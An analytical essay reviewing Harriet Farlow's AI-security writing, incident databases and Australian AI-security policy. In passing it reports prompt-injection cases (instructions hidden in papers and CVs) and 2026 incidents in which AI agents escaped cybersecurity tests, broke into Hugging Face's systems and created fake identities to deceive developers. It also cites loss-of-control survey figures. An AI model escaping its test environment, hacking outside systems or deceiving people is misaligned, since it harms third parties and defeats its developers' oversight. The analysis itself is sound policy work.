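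Analysts can also break the risk into parts and estimate each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) does this for attacks that use AI, estimating the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the resulting harm. This method doesn't need a complete count of incidents, and it would probably work for attacks on AI too. But expert judgement has to fill the gaps in the data, and experts may not be very good at guessing how common an attack is when few people have seen it.

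### What the incident databases count

The best-known source of cases, the AI Incident Database, compiles news coverage. Daniel Atherton, an editor there, told TIME that journalists cover only a subset of incidents and that not all of those reach the database. Security incidents are probably harder to see than most, since victims may not notice the attack and, as Farlow points out, may not want publicity. She also writes that no mandatory reporting rules exist specifically for attacks on AI. That now needs some qualification, because TIME notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report certain incidents. A company whose billing chatbot leaks a few addresses may well fall outside both laws. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, MITRE runs a site where companies can report attacks confidentially.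 This may lead to more cases being reported, though not necessarily made public.

Attacks on AI are a minority of the cases that reach the databases. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of the 426 incidents under "malicious actors" involve fraud, scams or manipulation, where people mostly use AI against other people. An earlier count from the AI Incident Database, using the same categories, had 283 incidents under malicious actors and 76 under privacy and security. The 76, which may include privacy failures that involved no attacker, is of the same order of magnitude as Farlow's 91.

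Careless labels can make AI security incidents look more common than they are, so a company can easily find an alarming number to show its board. According to the consultancy RockCyber, Stanford's AI Index counted 233 AI incidents of all kinds in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The security vendor Mindgard calls the same 233 "AI-related security incidents" in *AI Security Statistics & Benchmarks*. The dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has 7,725 entries, but they include research demonstrations and deepfakes.

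The people who run these databases know about the problem. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the American standards agency NIST, still lists "Accidents, Security, or Misuse?" as an open question and includes common data fields among the next steps. Some monitors already separate events from worries. The OECD's *AI Cybersecurity Tools Pose Imminent Global Risk, Prompting Regulatory and Insurance Shifts* (2026) classes a news story about insurers and AI hacking tools as a "hazard" because the story reported no attack.

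### How much evidence is there of attacks on AI?

Farlow concedes that there is limited public evidence of attackers exploiting AI flaws. *Position* (2024), a paper proposing a standard way to describe AI security incidents, takes a slightly more confident view and cites real cases such as malicious software packages and bypassed malware detectors. The two views are compatible because attacks can occur but be rare.

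Several of Farlow's examples need correcting or reclassifying. She writes that criminals in 2020 cloned the voice of a British energy company's chief technology officer and stole about £220,000. According to the original press reports, from 2019, the voice was that of the chief executive of the firm's German parent company, and the sum was €220,000. She rightly classifies the case as fraud that used AI. She writes that a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot sold a car for $1, but the chatbot only agreed to the sale, and no car changed hands. She attributes the market shock of early 2025 to the Chinese model DeepSeek R2, but it followed the release of R1. She also describes the Russian group Forest Blizzard as targeting AI research infrastructure. Microsoft's February 2024 report on the group describes it using language models to research satellites and radar, so she may have mistaken a user of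 AI for an attacker of it. None of this undermines her method, but anyone counting incidents would need to check the original reports.

By 2026 there was plenty of evidence of attacks that use AI. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The security company Sophos (2026) warned that the time attackers take to exploit a new flaw was shrinking faster than the time defenders take to patch it.

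There is less evidence of attacks on AI. Girnus and colleagues counted 2,130 newly disclosed flaws in AI products in 2025, about 35% more than the year before, but that count doesn't show how many were used in attacks. The *AI Security Incident Tracker*, run by the vendor PointGuard AI, includes researchers' demonstrations. In August 2026 its entries included laboratory attacks on agents that repair computer systems and a way to make Atlassian's AI assistant leak company data. The tracker also lists a real attack, in which someone put a backdoor in a release of LiteLLM, a software library that connects applications to many different models. That attacker tampered with ordinary software around the models rather than with a model. Prompt injection also happens outside the laboratory. Farlow and Sadhani's *Creative prompt injection in the wild*, from July 2025, discusses academic papers with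 instructions for AI reviewers hidden in the text. Farlow's caution therefore still seems right for attacks on models themselves, though less so for attacks on the software around them.

One of the most serious cases of 2026 is hard to classify. PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) recounts how hundreds of OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking ability, got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Incident Database records the case as a compromise of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. In Farlow's terms it was a safety failure at OpenAI, because no person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but Hugging Face's security team still had to deal with a break-in. A company that hosts AI models would therefore want the case included in an estimate of how likely incidents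 are, even though an analyst who counts only deliberate attacks by people would exclude it.

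## AI security, cyber security and Australian policy

A company that wants to protect its AI systems has to decide whether its cyber security team can do the job or it needs different people, tools and rules. Governments face the same choice when they write policy. Since 2023, Farlow has described the relationship between AI security and cyber security in three different ways.

### Extension, subset or overlap

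In 2023, Farlow and Banfield called AI security an extension of cyber security because it deals mainly with technical weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. By contrast, the abstract of Farlow's December 2025 Black Hat MEA talk, *Cyber security is a subset of AI security*, offered the "hot take" that cyber security would soon be part of AI security. Six months later, in *Practical AI Security*, she compared the two fields to the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram.

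The last two statements differ mainly in time frame. Farlow limits the Venn diagram to "our current technology", while the talk was about what would happen soon, so the two views are consistent. The 2023 wording is also loosely compatible with overlap, though it did suggest that the people who run cyber security should take on AI as well. That was a sensible suggestion for a government writing a cyber security strategy.

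The prediction that cyber security will become a subset of AI security is the hardest of the three to defend, because it implies that every cyber security problem will be an AI security problem. A thief who guesses a password and copies a payroll database has not attacked a model, and this will still be true when most software contains one. The prediction would be easier to defend if AI security included every crime in which the attacker uses AI, but Farlow's book separates the security of AI from the use of AI in phishing and fraud. Her 91 incidents can't show whether the prediction is right, because a collection of AI incidents doesn't show what share of all cyber incidents involve AI.

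### How different AI is from other software

In the chapter No Starch Press has put online, Farlow gives four main reasons to treat AI separately: models are hard to interpret, hard to patch, nondeterministic and deployed at large scale.

Interpretability matters most when a defender suspects tampering. A security team can check whether somebody swapped a model's file after release by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the original's, as it would for any other program. But if an attacker poisoned the training data, the fingerprint will match, and nobody can find the problem by reading the weights. Farlow mentions that a company can reduce this difficulty by choosing a simpler model, such as a decision tree, whose reasoning people can follow, though it may be less accurate. Farlow also mentions mechanistic interpretability, which researchers are developing to trace how the units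 inside a network produce its answers.

Conventional software is easier to patch than an AI model, but the difference is smaller in practice because some companies don't install available patches. Farlow describes a ransomware campaign that earned criminals $6 million in 2018 from flaws whose patches had been available for more than five years. Still, the affected companies could have fixed their servers at any time in those years, while the owner of a flawed model may have no patch to install. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, add that even after a model is repaired, it is unclear how to check that it works as well as before and no longer has the same weakness.

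Nondeterminism complicates testing as well as investigation, because a chatbot that refused a malicious request yesterday may comply with it today. Scale is the weakest of the four reasons, since email and operating systems are widely used too. Farlow's better point about scale is that agents connect to so many other systems that a security team may struggle to say where the system it is protecting ends.

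Farlow also reports the opposing view, that existing defences should deal with most threats to AI because models run inside ordinary computer systems. This view has considerable merit. Good Ancestors, a charity concerned with humanity's long-term future, sent the Australian government a submission called *Horizon 2* (2025), and Mileva advised on one section, about weaknesses that traditional software doesn't have. But the section's examples include a ChatGPT bug that let users see other people's chat history, and internal data that the Chinese company DeepSeek left open to the public. Neither failure depended on how a model learns, and conventional security work could have prevented both.

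The Department of Home Affairs' *2023–2030 Australian Cyber Security Strategy Horizon 2 Action Plan* (2026) cites an IBM finding that 97% of organisations reporting an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. This seems to support the same view, but the department doesn't say what share of organisations without an incident also lacked these controls. If that share was also about 97%, the missing controls may have made no difference.

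Overlap is the best of Farlow's three descriptions of how AI security relates to cyber security. Access controls can keep a stranger away from the training data, but they don't block an instruction that a job applicant hides in a CV, because the employer has asked applicants to send CVs.

### What Farlow and Banfield asked for

Farlow and Banfield made two main recommendations in their 2023 submission. The first was for the government to invest in a technical ecosystem for checking and auditing AI systems, including red teaming, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) and research on adapting cyber security frameworks to AI. The second was to create a way for academics to pass their discoveries to the industries affected.

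Their other recommendation was for policy and legislation to "mandate" the security of AI systems. They argued that companies such as Microsoft had led the way on secure software, but that organisations with less money would not have kept it up without regulation. They also pointed out that nobody regulated the AI red teams at Microsoft, Facebook and Google, so those teams might exist mainly to reassure the public. Under this recommendation, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), part of the Signals Directorate, would extend its role to AI and eventually manage AI security standards, share information and handle reporting obligations.

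The submission's evidence is weaker than its proposals. It cites a study by Siva Kumar and colleagues for the figure that over 90% of business leaders use AI, but that figure does not appear in the study. The researchers interviewed developers and security staff, not business leaders, and chose organisations that already had fairly mature machine learning, so they could not have measured how many businesses use AI. The nearest figure in the study is the share of organisations without the right tools to secure their machine learning, given as 25 of 28 in one place and 22 of 25 in another, both slightly under 90%.

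The study does support the claim that few organisations were prepared. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said it "looks futuristic" next to phishing and malware. Since 22 of the 28 were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, the average company was probably even less prepared. Most of the 28 were in the United States or Europe, so the study provides little evidence about Australia. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites another study, of 72 participants, that also found low awareness.

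The organisations worried about different attacks from the one Farlow and Banfield described. Ten said data poisoning would hurt them most, and none chose physical adversarial examples, such as the patterned glasses. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest this was because the organisations did not make things like cars or drones.

Farlow and Banfield also write that researchers had proved such techniques work in banking, medicine and communications, and that fake transactions might crash the stock market. Both papers they cite for this are about image classifiers.

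### What the government did

The final strategy, the Department of Home Affairs' *2023–2030 Australian Cyber Security Strategy* (2023), came out in November 2023. In it, the government promised to support "security by design" for AI and to put the right guardrails in place, but didn't say what the guardrails would be. It made more specific promises about quantum computers, which may one day break today's encryption, saying it would set standards and update the Signals Directorate's security manual. The accompanying Department of Home Affairs' *2023–2030 Australian Cyber Security Strategy Action Plan* (2023) put Home Affairs and the industry department in charge of the AI work and gave the Signals Directorate only a contributing role.

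The ACSC nevertheless moved into AI quickly. Within days of the strategy's release, the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) announced that it was expanding its AI guidance. According to its *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence* (2024), the directorate and international partners published advice for medium and large organisations in January 2024. The advice covers models that an organisation runs itself or rents, but it is about using AI securely rather than building secure AI. CADE's *Australia and New Zealand issue guidance on artificial intelligence and cyber security* reports that a separate guide for small businesses followed.

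In May 2026 the ACSC and agencies from the other Five Eyes countries published a guide to AI agents. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the agencies recommend building in security controls from the start and giving agents low-risk tasks first. This is close to what Farlow and Banfield wanted when they asked the ACSC to share information about AI security, although businesses can ignore the advice.

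The National AI Plan of December 2025 went against their request for new legislation. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains in the plan's chapter on risk, *Keep Australians safe*, that the government will rely on existing laws and regulators, and add targeted laws where it finds gaps. The closest thing to a mandate is the Protective Security Policy Framework, whose requirements most federal departments must follow when they authorise AI systems.

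The plan also announced an Australian AI Safety Institute to test AI systems, monitor risks and advise regulators. This meets part of the request for a technical ecosystem, though the institute's remit covers much more than deliberate attacks.

In the second phase of its cyber strategy, from 2026 to 2028, the government plans to work with regulators and industry to learn about more AI incidents in critical infrastructure, using existing forums for sharing information. It will also check whether its crisis plans suit a major AI incident. None of the listed actions requires businesses to secure their AI systems. The government has not yet made security compulsory for AI outside its own agencies, although it is making federal agencies plan for quantum computers and has enforced security standards for consumer smart devices since March 2026.

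| Request in 2023 | What followed | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Include AI security in the strategy | A general promise of security by design | In part |
| Invest in testing, assurance and audit | The AI Safety Institute | In part |
| Mandate the security of AI systems | Requirements for federal departments, advice for businesses | In part |
| Have the ACSC advise on AI security | Guidance from 2023 onwards | Yes |
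| Have the ACSC handle reporting obligations for AI | Plans for more information sharing, but no reporting duty specific to AI | No |

No public source seems to credit Farlow and Banfield's submission with any of this. The government had other reasons to act, including the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which Australia joined in November 2023 and which the strategy mentions.

Good Ancestors complained in August 2025 that the government had taken few tangible steps. It asked the government to name AI security in the strategy and to set minimum practices modelled on the "Essential Eight", the Signals Directorate's list of basic cyber defences. It also named Mileva as an example of the Australian companies the government should help grow, including through procurement. Mileva had advised on the submission and stood to gain from it, though the request may be reasonable.

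### Would compulsory rules help?

Farlow and Banfield's argument for compulsion is fairly strong for companies that rent their models, because a legal duty would make it harder for these companies and their providers to leave security to each other. One organisation told Siva Kumar and colleagues that it expected its machine learning provider to handle security, and Farlow's clients similarly point to Microsoft.

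More rules would also have drawbacks. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *2025 Review* (2025), businesses complained about overlapping regulations and told the government that compliance reporting was taking cyber security staff away from protecting systems. A rule requiring a particular defence for AI could also go out of date quickly, and there is too little evidence on how often attacks happen to show which defence to require.

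Incident reporting is probably the best place to start, because it would help fill that gap in the evidence. Australia has a precedent. Since November 2024, regulators have not been able to use information about a cyber incident that an organisation voluntarily gives the Signals Directorate. The share of organisations that responded when the Directorate contacted them about suspicious activity rose from 53% in the second half of 2024 to 67% in the first half of 2025. The department acknowledges that several factors may have contributed, but at least one hesitant organisation began sharing details after hearing about the protection. A similar protection could make companies more willing to report attacks on their AI systems.

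### Should AI security come before AI safety?

Farlow argued in the Black Hat MEA abstract that AI security, "not AI safety", should be the primary concern for security professionals. This is a narrower claim than saying that AI security matters more to the world than AI safety. The abstract does not give her reasons, but one plausible reason is the division of labour. An electricity company's security team cannot change the goals of a model it rents, but it can restrict what outsiders send to the model and what the model can do.

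Good Ancestors worries more about loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human control, for example by copying or improving itself. It surveyed 64 experts on AI, security, law and policy about five threats, and 93% of them rated the government's measures against loss of control as inadequate. Only 18% thought it likely to cause even moderate harm in Australia within five years, but 54% thought the harm would be catastrophic if it happened, meaning more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in damage.

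The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) puts the chance of loss of control at 10–20% over five years and compares the risk to that of a pandemic. The article appears to use the same survey, so it is not independent support. These figures are expert judgements about something with no track record, and are at least as uncertain as estimates of how often attacks on AI happen.

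The survey can't show whether security or safety should come first, because it had no questions about attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection. The threats it covered were loss of control, unreliable agents, agents that exceed their authority, misuse of models that anyone can download, and easier access to dangerous capabilities such as bioweapons.

Good Ancestors' best argument is that loss of control over AI is itself a cyber security problem. Security teams plan for attackers with human abilities and motives, which an escaped AI system might not have.

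Events in 2026 gave concrete examples of this argument. The OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* describes models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that went beyond their cyber security tests, in some cases hacking other companies' systems or creating fake identities to deceive real developers. As at Hugging Face, a safety failure at the developer became a security problem for the affected company, which probably did not know at first whether a person was responsible.

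Farlow's definition of AI security may be starting to widen. In 2023 she and Banfield defined it as protection from an adversary's "deliberate subterfuge". The section of Good Ancestors' submission that Mileva advised on includes deliberate attacks "either by humans or other AI". This wider definition covers an escaped agent that breaks into a company, at least from that company's side, but it separates security from safety less neatly than a definition based on human intent. In the book's chapter on safety, Farlow asks how language models and agents affect the line between intentional and unintentional threats.

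Her advice to put AI security first therefore makes sense for a bank or an electricity company, where the same access limits, logs and monitoring help against both criminals and stray AI agents. It is poor advice for the security staff of a company that develops advanced models, who have to keep outsiders away from the model and also keep the model inside its test environment. The 2026 cases suggest that they should treat the second task as part of their job.

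### Wider worries

Farlow's concerns about AI go beyond AI security and cyber security. In the conclusion to her book, she calls herself an "AI optimist at heart" but worries that the industry is not closing security gaps quickly enough, that a few people will profit enormously while many others lose their jobs, and that politics is turning AI into a tool for driving nations apart. In the final chapter, she also raises climate change and the question of what advanced AI means for being human. She presents several of these topics as open questions that she hopes readers will help answer.

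Better security would do little about job losses, which can happen when an AI system works as its owner intended. The politicisation of AI affects her policy proposals more directly. She and Banfield asked for consistent rules across countries because companies sell the same models across borders. Australia has achieved that consistency with its closest intelligence partners, at least for voluntary guidance, but binding rules would need agreement among many more governments.
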